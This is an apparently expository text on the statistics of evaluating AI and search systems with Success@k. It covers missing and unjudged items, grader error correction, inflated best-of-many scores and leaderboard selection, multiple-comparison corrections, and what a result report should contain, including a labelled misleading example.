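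Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox and found that the trained model's lead shrank as k grew, but the original model did not overtake it. The trained model was about nine points better on single attempts. At k = 5 the difference was no longer significant, and at k = 20 the two were almost indistinguishable. With only 20 attempts per task, each task counts as 0 or 1 at k = 20, so a small difference would be hard to detect.

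Some published reversals in rank between small and large k are too small to be meaningful. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of generating text with a diffusion language model, which fills in words in any order. On the 2024 AIME contest, one method led another by 9.3% to 7.9% at k = 1 but trailed it by 31.0% to 32.3% at a larger k. The contest has 30 problems, so each lead is less than half a problem.

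An equal attempt budget also means counting every attempt. If a system privately tries a task three times and submits the answer that passes its own tests, its pass@1 should be compared with that of a rival allowed to do the same. An equal k can also be unfair when attempts differ in price. If Y costs a third as much per attempt as X, the same money buys one attempt from X, with a 48.0% success rate, or three from Y, with a 57.8% success rate if the user can recognize a correct answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes.

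## How do missing, unjudged and misjudged items change a score?

Missing items leave a score uncertain by their share of the set, so if 5% of items are missing, the full-set score could fall anywhere in a 5-point range. Unjudged search results make the score a minimum, and grading errors can raise or lower it. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't fix these problems, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for them.

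### The denominator

Suppose a team plans 100 items. The system succeeds on 55, fails on 37 and times out on 8. Its score is 55/92 = 59.8% of the completed items but 55% of all items. If every item that timed out would have succeeded with more time, the score would be 63%. With s successes and m missing items out of N planned, the score lies between

s/N and (s + m)/N

These bounds are m/N apart, here eight percentage points, and they need no assumption about the missing items. They describe only these 100 items, so the lower bound of 55% is not the lower end of a confidence interval. A range that also allows for item noise runs from 45%, the lower Wilson limit for 55 successes, to 72%, the upper Wilson limit for 63.

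Dropping the missing items amounts to assuming that the system would have succeeded on 59.8% of them. That is seldom plausible, because long tasks time out more often and tend to be harder. Suppose 80 of the tasks are short and 20 are long, and all eight timeouts are on long tasks. The system succeeded on 52 of the short tasks (65%) and on 3 of the 12 long tasks it finished (25%). If it would also have succeeded on 25% of the eight that timed out, its score would be 57%. Even 57% may be too high, since the tasks that timed out were probably the longest.

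Whether a timeout counts as a failure depends on what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show how often users get a correct answer within this time limit, a timeout is a failure and the score is 55%. A crash in the testing software is not evidence about the system, so the bounds apply to items lost that way.

The rule for scoring these items can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried five prompt wordings on the multiple-choice test MMLU. One wording lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the resulting answers were unfinished. Without that wording, differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including it and scoring the unfinished answers as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

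Two systems should be compared on the same full list of items. Suppose the first system succeeds on 55 of 100 items and times out on eight, so it scores 55% on the full list and 59.8% on the 92 items it completed. A rival that completes all 100 items and succeeds on 57 beats the 55% but trails the 59.8%. If each system's score covers only the items it completed, a system gains by timing out on items it would have failed. Comparing the two on the 92 items that both completed removes this advantage, but the result describes an easier set. If the outcomes of the timed-out items are unknown, the first system is somewhere between two points worse and six points better than its rival.

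### Reruns and credited hits

A results table can look complete because someone has already filled in the missing results. Yang, Tao and Huang (2026) tested Idea2Prior, a system that finds a research paper from a rough description of its idea. They used 30 queries, ten at each of three levels of difficulty, and counted a hit when the intended paper was among the first five results. Idea2Prior had 16 hits, ChatGPT's Deep Research 13 and Gemini's 11.

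On the ten easy queries, Idea2Prior at first had only five hits. The researchers reran attempts that had failed for operational reasons, and the count rose to nine. ChatGPT's total includes one hit that nobody observed, which they credited under an earlier convention. The paper discloses both decisions, so a reader can recount:

| Counting rule | Idea2Prior | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 16 (53.3%) | 13 (43.3%) |
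| Without the credited hit | 16 (53.3%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| Also without the reruns on easy queries | 12 (40.0%) | 12 (40.0%) |

The published lead is three queries, and the reruns alone added four. Reruns are reasonable for measuring how good a system is when it works, and Yang and colleagues state that their figures do not measure first-attempt reliability. Reruns also increase the time per easy query, from 8.9 minutes for the selected runs to 13.0 when every attempt is counted.

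Even the published lead is weak evidence. The unpaired test on 16 and 13 hits gives p = 0.44. The medium and hard queries also describe the same papers in different words, so there are fewer than 30 independent targets. The researchers do not claim a statistically established advantage.

### Tasks that will not run

OpenAI's score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified covers 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the other 23, which could not run on the company's infrastructure. The score equals about 357 solved tasks. Counting the 23 as failures lowers it to about 71.5%, and counting them all as successes raises it to about 76.1%.

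OpenAI had made the first of these calculations for GPT-4.1 earlier that year. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* omits the same 23 tasks and notes that scoring them as zero would lower the model's result from 54.6% to 52.1%. The GPT-5 announcement gives only the score with the tasks omitted.

The omission affects comparisons with other companies' models. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%. Anthropic used all 500 tasks and noted that OpenAI's scores came from the smaller set.

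| Treatment of the 23 tasks | GPT-5 | Lead over Claude Opus 4.1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 74.9% | 0.4 |
| Counted as failures | 71.5% | −3.0 |
| Counted as successes | 76.1% | 1.6 |

GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 skipped tasks to tie. A 0.4-point gap is too small to distinguish the models anyway, since each score has a standard error of about two points. Comparisons among OpenAI's models are safer because GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 skipped the same tasks.

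Other evaluators have used different lists of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Sonnet 3.7's score covered 489 tasks, while Epoch AI, a research organization, runs 484. Tasks are typically left out because their tests need network access or their software versions conflict. Counting these tasks as failures penalizes the model for faults in the test setup, but it gives a minimum for the score. The better solution is to repair the tasks, as Anthropic did for its later releases.

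### Keeping every scheduled item

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Language Decision*, show that it is practical to account for every scheduled episode even in a large experiment. They scheduled 4,491 episodes of games and household tasks to test a method for guiding fast decision models. Eleven ended in interface failures, such as a server error, and they kept all eleven in the denominator as failures.

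They then checked whether this rule affected the result. On the household benchmark ALFWorld, 132 of the 134 cases ran without an interface failure under all nine conditions. For one model, guidance raised the number of successes from 33 to 108 on all 134 cases, a gain of about 56 percentage points, and from 32 to 107 on those 132 cases, a gain of about 57. No assumption about the two missing cases could have changed the conclusion.

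Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks and kept one record for each model and task, 840 in all. Runs that exhausted their limit on dialogue or tool calls stayed in the denominator. Yu and colleagues retried a run only after a network failure. This rule introduces little bias as long as network failures are unrelated to a task's difficulty, an assumption that is easier to defend for a lost connection than for a timeout. Retrying after a network failure also differs from running a task again and choosing the better result. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the 840 records don't show how often a first attempt failed for technical reasons.

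### Unjudged search results

In search evaluations, relevance judgments are missing within each item because nobody can read millions of documents for every query. Test collections therefore rely on pooling, which *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) describes. Assessors judge a pool of the top results from several systems, and researchers assume that every document outside it is irrelevant. For the TREC-8 collection, 71 submissions contributed their top 100 documents, and assessors made 86,830 judgments for 50 topics. A 2021 TREC collection started from only the top ten.

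Treating unjudged documents as non-relevant makes Success@k a lower bound. A query with a known relevant document in the top k is a success whatever the unjudged documents contain, but a query counted as a failure may become a success if any of its top k results is unjudged. A system that contributed to the pool has no unjudged results in its top k as long as k is no larger than the pool's depth. A newer system can return relevant documents that no assessor has seen.

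Suppose systems A and B, graded with old judgments, have 60 and 50 successes on 100 queries. Among A's 40 failures, 25 lists contain an unjudged document, and among B's 50 failures, 30 do. A's score is then between 60% and 85%, and B's is between 50% and 80%. If the two systems returned different unjudged documents, A could be anywhere from 20 points worse than B to 35 points better, so A's higher minimum does not prove that it is better.

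*Evaluating search relevance part 1*, a study by the search software company Elastic, gives part of the answer to how often unjudged results are relevant. Elastic searched the BEIR collections with BM25, a standard keyword method, and then reordered the results with five newer models. On most of the collections, only about 5% to 15% of the top ten results had been judged. Even a perfect system would have a low share of judged results on most BEIR collections, because they record only relevant documents, often one or two per query.

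Elastic took 100 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, and looked at the five highest-ranked passages from one of the newer models that were not marked as relevant for each query. Human judges found 288 of these 500 passages (57.6%) relevant, more than twice the 107 that the collection marks as relevant for the same queries.

The 57.6% figure is not the share of failed queries that were really successes, because some of the queries already had a marked passage near the top and others may have had several relevant unmarked ones. Elastic did not repeat the check on BM25's results, so the study doesn't show whether old judgments lower the scores of newer retrievers more than those of older ones. Neither BM25 nor the newer models consistently had a higher share of judged results. On Touche2020, a collection of arguments, 39% of BM25's top ten had judgments, compared with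 30% to 38% for the newer models. On most other collections the newer models had the higher share, probably because they found more of the known answers.

A score can also be too low when each query has only one designated answer. One of the hard queries for Idea2Prior suggests only that maps might allow for disagreement over a neighborhood's edges. Yang and colleagues accept that several papers can fit such a description, but only the intended one counts as a hit. Each of the three systems' scores is therefore a lower bound on the share of queries for which it found a suitable paper.

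Elastic recommends judging fewer queries more fully, while the research by Webber and colleagues and by Carterette and colleagues supported using many queries with few judgments each. Either approach can be right for Success@k. Shallow judging works well if it covers the top k results of every system in the comparison, but it fails when the judgments are reused to score a later system. In the example above, assessors would need to look only at the 55 lists whose outcome is undecided, and could stop at the first relevant document in each. They should not know which system returned the document.

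### Grading errors

Judged items can also be wrong. Let p be the true success rate, u the share of correct results that the grader accepts, and v the share of wrong results that it accepts. The measured rate is then

p × u + (1 − p) × v

Yu and colleagues provide an example. Their benchmark checks whether a customer-service agent followed the required procedures, partly by means of a language model that reads the transcript. An expert reviewed 120 transcripts to refine this grader:

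| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| Expert rejects | 10 | 83 | 93 |
| Total | 33 | 87 | 120 |

The grader's labels match the expert's on 88% of transcripts, but they give a success rate of 27.5% instead of 22.5%. The grader accepts 85.2% of the correct transcripts and 10.8% of the wrong ones. Because there are many more wrong transcripts than correct ones, this results in ten false positives and only four false negatives.

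The same grader would underrate a better agent. Its errors cancel at a true success rate of about 42%:

| True success rate | Rate measured by this grader |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% |
| 22.5% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 48.0% |
| 80% | 70.3% |
| 100% | 85.2% |

If the error rates are the same for two systems, the grader preserves their order but multiplies the gap between them by u − v. Here a true lead of ten points would appear as 7.4. Different error rates are more dangerous because they can create a gap between equally good systems. Suppose two systems both have a true success rate of 55%, and the grader accepts 90% of their correct answers. If it also accepts 20% of one system's wrong answers but only 5% of the other's, perhaps because the first system's answers are more persuasive, their scores will be about 58% and 52%.

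Yu and colleagues graded 720 transcripts again with another model. The overall success rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, and the two graders agreed on 92% of transcripts. But GLM-5.1 went from 26 successes to 34 while GPT-5.4 went from 25 to 24, so GLM-5.1's lead grew from one task to ten. The comparison does not show which grader was right.

Automatic tests also misjudge some solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected fixes that worked.

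Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, so the faults could hide a large part of a strong model's ability. But the audit cannot establish the error rate for all 500 tasks, because it selected tasks that o3 had trouble with. Tests that reject good solutions would turn up in that selection, while tests that accept bad solutions would be more common among the tasks that o3 passed.

### Correcting with a human-checked sample

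Solving the formula for p gives the corrected success rate:

p = (measured rate − v)/(u − v)

For the 120 transcripts, the corrected rate is (0.275 − 0.108)/(0.852 − 0.108) = 22.5%, which necessarily matches the expert's own figure. The correction is useful for other items scored by the same grader. If the grader accepted 60 of 100 new results, the corrected rate would be 66.2%.

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because u and v are estimates, and u is based on only 27 transcripts. The corrected score's standard error, including this uncertainty, is about 9.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the uncorrected 60%. The checked sample also has to resemble the new items. Yu and colleagues developed the grader using the same sample, which contains transcripts from one agent, labeled by one expert. The error rates measured on it may therefore be too low and may not hold for other agents.

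A simpler method doesn't require u and v. An expert checks a random sample of the items. The evaluator subtracts the grader's score on that sample from the expert's and adds the difference to the grader's overall score. In the 120 transcripts, that difference is −5 points. If the grader also accepted 27.5% of 1,000 further items of the same kind, the corrected score would be 22.5%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The 120 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 3.8 points, so in this simple form the 1,000 automatic grades reduce it only slightly.

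With an evaluation set of only about a hundred items, having people check every result usually makes more sense. They should see the two systems' answers in random order and without the systems' names, so that any checking errors are at least similar for both. Checking only the items where the grader gave the systems different verdicts would find false differences but miss real ones where it wrongly gave both the same verdict.

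### How far grading uncertainty is understated

Evaluators can measure how much a score depends on the choice of grader even without a known correct answer. Messing compared ordinary standard errors with broader ones that also include variation between graders, prompt wordings and their combinations. In applications to safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the broader ones.

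In the safety application, three language models graded 141 responses. Differences between the graders' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three graders and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many runs. Using every combination of five wordings, three graders and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many runs as using one of each, and would reduce the standard error by only a further 5%.

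More items can make the ordinary interval less trustworthy. Messing also tested graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Ordinary 95% intervals from one grader with one prompt wording were meant to contain the average verdict across three graders and five wordings. They did so reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the added comparisons reduced item noise without reducing the effect of the choice of grader and wording.

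Adding items reduces item noise but not the noise from the choice of grader. Suppose that with 100 items, the standard error is 5 points from item noise and 3 points from the choice of grader. The total is then 5.8 points, and leaving out the grader understates it by 14%. With 2,000 items, item noise falls to 1.1 points but the total is still 3.2, so leaving out the grader understates it by 65%. Small sets can have this problem too. In the safety application, the graders were the largest source of variance even though there were only 141 responses.

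Messing's method measures agreement among graders, so it can miss errors they share. If three graders all accepted the same persuasive wrong answer, the method would produce a narrow interval around the wrong score, and only a comparison with human judgments or known answers would reveal the error.

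## What happens when the best of many results is reported?

The highest of several scores usually overstates that system's true success rate, because the top system tends to have benefited from chance as well as ability. If 20 systems all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested independently on 100 items, the best will score about 59% on average. Statistical corrections can limit false claims that the top system beats a baseline, but they don't lower its inflated score. The surest remedy is to test that system once on items that weren't used to choose it.

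### How lucky the winner is

With 100 items and a true rate of 50%, each score has a standard error of five percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 20 such scores would average about 59.3% (50 + 1.87 × 5).

Systems usually run on the same items, which weakens the effect. An easy set of items raises every score and gives no system an advantage, so the winner benefits only from the luck it doesn't share with the others. If the results of any two systems have a correlation of ρ across items, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The table gives the average top score, in percent, when every system's true rate is 50%:

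| Number of systems | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 58.9 | 54.0 |

Real differences in quality also reduce the upward bias in the best score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models on 500 tasks. With true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score was about 1.2 points too high, and the worse model won 43% of the time. With true rates of 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won, and its score was less than 0.01 points too high.

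An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score is wrong because it doesn't account for choosing the highest score. The Wilson interval for 60 successes out of 100 starts at 50.2%, just above the true rate of 50% in this example. One system has a 2.8% chance of scoring 60 or more, but the best of 20 independent systems has a 44% chance, so the winner's 95% interval misses its true rate 44% of the time.

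### Choices that create the effect

Any choice a team makes after seeing the scores can create this bias. The team may try several model variants and prompts, or compute Success@k for several values of k, and then report the result with the largest lead.

Reporting the best result among subsets is especially risky because subsets are small. If two equally good systems differ on 26% of queries, and a team divides 100 queries into ten topics of ten, the new system will lead by an average of about 25 percentage points on its best topic. Stopping at the first significant result also raises the false positive rate, from 5% to about 14% for a team that tests after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 queries.

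Training seeds are different because a lucky seed can produce a model that really is better. If seeds shift scores by a standard deviation of two points, the best of five models will score about 2.3 points above the training method's average. Its score is fair for that model but overstates how well the method typically performs.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied automatic prompt search with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Much of that gap is probably a real difference in quality, because the reference is close to the average score of all the shortlisted prompts. When the researchers chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the gap shrank by 0.7 to 0.9 points,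 which is a better estimate of how much luck contributed than the full gap.

The theorem search study, in which the new engine led Gemini by 18 points at k = 20, had no separate test set. Alexander and colleagues ran their evaluation queries on a smaller collection of theorems to help choose the embedding model, its instructions, the model that summarizes each theorem, and how much of the paper that model sees. The mathematicians wrote the queries without seeing the collection, but this doesn't prevent the selection effect.

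Selection is very unlikely to explain the whole lead. Even the best of 30 equally good, unrelated versions would score only about ten points too high on 111 queries, and the real versions were closely related, which probably made the inflation smaller. The researchers also did not always keep the top scorer. On the smaller collection, summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 put the right theorem in the top twenty for 84% of queries, compared with 74% for a DeepSeek model, but the final engine uses DeepSeek. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the engine beats Gemini on queries like these. The 45.0% score may still somewhat overestimate performance on new queries, and the study does not establish that the chosen settings are the best.

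### Public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues estimated how much 14 leaderboards overstate the top score. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample was above its score on the full set. They then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. Five of the leaderboards illustrate the range:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Models | Top score | Estimated excess (points) |
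|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 |

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because the 0.9 comes from the leaderboard in early 2026. The method can also overcorrect. In the simulation with a ten-point gap, it subtracted about 0.2 points from a score that was hardly inflated.

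These estimates cover only the models on the leaderboard, so they miss any selection that happened before submission. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

Two identical copies of one model, submitted to measure the effect of luck, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. With the same margin, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

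Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is still convincing because any difference between the copies' scores must be noise. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

### Corrections for several comparisons

If a team runs m independent tests at the 5% level and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m. That is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20.

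Suppose a team compares five new versions with its baseline and sorts the p-values. A version counts as significant if its p-value is within the limit, subject to the rules below the table:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
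| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant versions | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Without a correction, four versions would be significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test. According to *Etymologia* (2015), the correction is named after Carlo Emilio Bonferroni but was first attributed to Olive Jean Dunn.

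Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large, which here is 0.020.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 × rank/5, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. *TRIAGE* recommends this method for large exploratory studies but prefers the stricter guarantee where errors are severe, as in clinical trials.

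In the running example, suppose A is one of five versions the team compared with B. With 26 discordant queries, the uncorrected mid-p test requires a split of at least 19 to 7, or a lead of 12 points. Bonferroni's correction raises this minimum to 20 to 6 for five comparisons and 21 to 5 for 20 comparisons. A's split of 18 to 8 is below all three thresholds.

The same division works for intervals, so the best of 20 systems gets a 99.75% interval instead of a 95% one. If the winner has 60 successes out of 100, the interval runs from 45% to 73%. It is wide enough to allow for the selection, though its center is still too high.

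### Are half of uncorrected results false?

Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, tested these corrections on three TREC collections. They repeatedly drew two separate sets of topics, ran the same comparisons on both, and checked whether the conclusions agreed. They used nDCG, which gives graded scores, so the exact figures would differ for Success@k.

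The largest collection involved 435 comparisons between systems from the same research team. The table gives the average number of significant differences. Tukey's method is a correction for comparing every pair in a group.

| Topics | No correction | Tukey | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 72 | 35 | 6 |
| 25 | 143 | 72 | 45 |
| 50 | 198 | 109 | 99 |
| 125 | 264 | 167 | 178 |

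Ferro and Sanderson conclude that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significant results are probably false positives, but their counts contradict this for all but the smallest sets. If there were no real difference within any of the 435 pairs, tests at the 5% level would produce about 22 false positives. With 25 topics, the uncorrected test found 143 significant differences, so at most about 15% of them should be false, and with 50 topics the limit is 11%. Most of the differences that lost significance after correction were probably real but too small for the stricter test to detect. But with only five topics, false positives could make up most of the uncorrected results.

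Ferro and Sanderson found that significant differences between systems from one team were two to three times as inconsistent across topic sets as those between all the submitted systems. A team's systems tend to be variants of one another, so the true differences are small, as they usually are when a paper compares versions of its own system. Voorhees and Buckley found the opposite in 2002, which Ferro and Sanderson suspect was due to how that study selected and combined its results. Some of the inconsistency is due to low statistical power, since a small real difference can easily be significant on one topic set and not on the other.

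Low power is also the main argument against correcting every comparison. For 100 queries like those in the running example, Bonferroni's correction for ten comparisons reduces the power to detect a 14-point lead from 80% to about 50%. Another problem is that no obvious rule determines which comparisons a correction should count together. A team that reports more of its experiments also should not have to meet a stricter standard than one that hides them.

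A reasonable compromise is to choose one main comparison beforehand and test it at the 5% level. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* advises clinical researchers to name only one primary outcome in advance. The other comparisons can be exploratory, with a correction if the team wants to claim any of them as established. *Synaptic and dendritic architecture of different types of hippocampal somatostatin interneurons* follows a similar policy in neuroscience. It reports all its planned comparisons of cell shape without correction but applies a Bonferroni correction to 267 physiological features. Planning a comparison does not make a false positive less likely at the 5% level, but reporting every comparison lets readers see how many chances there were for one.

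### Agents that reuse a benchmark

A self-improving agent can make hundreds of comparisons on one benchmark. Sun and colleagues identify three ways it can adopt a useless change. It picks the best of several candidates in each round, repeats this over many rounds, and designs later candidates in response to earlier results on the same items. Ordinary corrections cover the selection and the repetition, but they assume that the test data did not influence the candidates' design.

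Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any, and never reveals a score. This makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned from the benchmark. With K candidates per round and p acceptances before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories. For any one history, the next candidates don't otherwise depend on the evaluation items, so an ordinary paired test is valid. REUSE divides its total error rate, α, among all the tests that could occur in any history. Each test and its accompanying lower bound on the improvement share an error allowance of

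α / (t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

If α is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the run is a true improvement. This guarantee holds only if the evaluation set consists of independent random items that nobody used in development.

The procedure is very hard to pass with a small evaluation set. Suppose each round has eight candidates, 26 of the 100 queries are discordant, and half of each allowance goes to the test. In the first round, a candidate must win at least 22 of the 26, a lead of 18 points. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, the allowance is about two in a billion, so even winning all 26 would not be enough.

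Sun and colleagues tried the method on a forest-cover classification task with far larger evaluation sets. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier. They repeated the experiment 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to judge which accepted changes were real improvements. These are the results with 2,000 evaluation items:

| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | False improvements in all 30 runs | Final true gain (points) |
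|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score above the current system | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Bonferroni over all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 |

REUSE did better than Bonferroni partly because it uses more of its error allowance in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 items, Bonferroni nearly matched it, gaining 6.9 points against REUSE's 7.2.

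Accepting the highest score produced as good a final system as REUSE did, so the false improvements did little lasting harm on this task. REUSE's advantage was that its accepted changes could be trusted. Bonferroni also accepted no false improvements, even though it lacks REUSE's protection against adaptive design, so the experiment does not show that this protection was necessary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that studies of real benchmarks often find less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts.

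### A held-out set and a fixed rule

A held-out set is a set of items that the team uses only for the final test. A high score on the development items may reflect luck, but that luck does not carry over to new, independent items. If the team tests only the chosen system against the baseline on this set, it makes one comparison and does not need to correct for multiple comparisons.

Xu and colleagues tested this idea by ranking models on half of each leaderboard's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The leader's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average. The correction by Xu and colleagues reduced this gap to 0.7 points, so it is a useful substitute when there are no held-out items.

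Splitting a small set widens the final interval. If a team uses 50 of its 100 queries for development, the half-width grows from about 10 points to 13. Zhang and colleagues fix a shortlist of prompts, repeatedly split a separate pool of items into a part for choosing and a part for scoring, and average the results. This makes the estimate depend less on any one split. They also weight the prompts by their scores instead of always choosing the top one. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, always choosing the top one reduced the coverage of their 95% intervals to 89.8%, while weighting kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%. The resulting estimate describes the whole selection procedure, not any single prompt.

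The team can use the held-out set only once. If it changes the system after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same items, those items have become development data. Related items also have to stay on the same side of the split, because the held-out result may still be too favorable if a development query and a held-out query concern the same document.

Before the final test, the team should settle on the system, the baseline, k, the items, the statistical test and the stopping point. For example, it could choose the version with the highest Success@10 on the development queries, then compare it with B on 200 held-out queries using one two-sided mid-p test at the 5% level. At the usual rate of disagreement, this test has about 80% power to detect a true lead of ten points. A team with only 100 queries in total can choose a promising version but will often be unable to confirm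 a lead of that size.

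## What should a report of a Success@k result contain?

A report of a Success@k result should let a reader recalculate the uncertainty and see what the score leaves out. For a comparison of two systems, this takes eight entries, which fit into one paragraph and a small table:

1. The value of k and the rule for what counts as correct. The rule can change both the scores and the order of the systems. On the customer-service benchmark by Yu and colleagues, agents passed 69.3% of runs when only the final outcome counted and 13.8% when they also had to follow the required procedure. The two rules ranked the seven models differently.
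2. The number of successes and of planned items, such as 60 of 100, because nobody can work out a standard error from a percentage alone. The source of the items belongs here too, since the usual intervals assume a random draw.
3. The interval's method and confidence level. "60 ± 5" means roughly 50 to 70 at the 95% level if the 5 is a standard error, but 55 to 65 if it is already the half-width of a 95% interval.
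4. The difference between the systems with a paired interval, and the number of items on which only the first or only the second succeeded. Scores of 60% and 50% on 100 items are compatible with p-values from 0.002 to 0.34.
5. The number of runs per item and the kind of noise the interval covers. An interval based only on reruns of the same items leaves out the uncertainty about new ones.
6. Exclusions, timeouts, retries and unjudged results, because a lead of a few points can depend entirely on how the team counted them.
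7. The number of systems, prompts and settings the team tried on these items. The best of many usually has a score that is too high.
8. A file with every system's result on every item. Without it, nobody can make a paired comparison with a later system.

### A model report and a misleading one

A team could report the running example as follows. Details the example has not yet specified, such as k = 10, are invented.

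> We tested search systems A and B on the same 100 queries, drawn at random from last month's search log. A query is a success if at least one of the first ten results is relevant (Success@10). A succeeded on 60 queries and B on 50. A's lead is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 20 points. A alone succeeded on 18 queries and B alone on 8 (two-sided mid-p McNemar test, p = 0.052). With 100 queries, we could reliably detect only leads of about 14 points or more. The interval accounts for the random choice of queries. Both systems return the same list every time, so we ran each once. Assessors judged the first ten results of both systems for every query, without knowing which system had returned them. We excluded no queries. A is the best of five versions that we tried on these queries, so its score is probably too high, and the p-value does not correct for this. The results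 suggest that A is better than B but do not establish it. The attached file contains the results of all five versions on each query.

| | A | B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 10 more |
| Success@10 | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| 95% interval | 50.2% to 69.1% (Wilson) | 40.4% to 59.6% (Wilson) | 0.0 to 19.6 points (Newcombe, paired) |
| Queries on which only this system succeeded | 18 | 8 | p = 0.052 |
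| Runs per query | 1 | 1 | |
| Queries excluded | 0 | 0 | |

A misleading report could use the same data without a single false number:

> Our system sets a new state of the art with a hit rate of 60%, a 20% improvement over the baseline. The gain is significant, since the 95% confidence interval starts at 50.2%, above the baseline's 50%. A repeat run gave identical results, which confirms that the finding is robust.

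| Misleading report | Model report | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Hit rate" | Success@10, with a definition | Without k, nobody can compare the score with another |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | The percentage could come from 100 queries or 10,000 |
| "20% improvement" | 10 points | The relative figure sounds twice as large |
| A's interval against B's score | An interval for the lead | The first treats B's score as exact |
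| No discordant counts | 18 and 8 | Readers cannot check the claim of significance |
| Identical runs as proof of robustness | The intervals cover the choice of queries | A deterministic engine always repeats itself, on lucky queries too |
| One system | The best of five versions | The reader does not learn about the selection |

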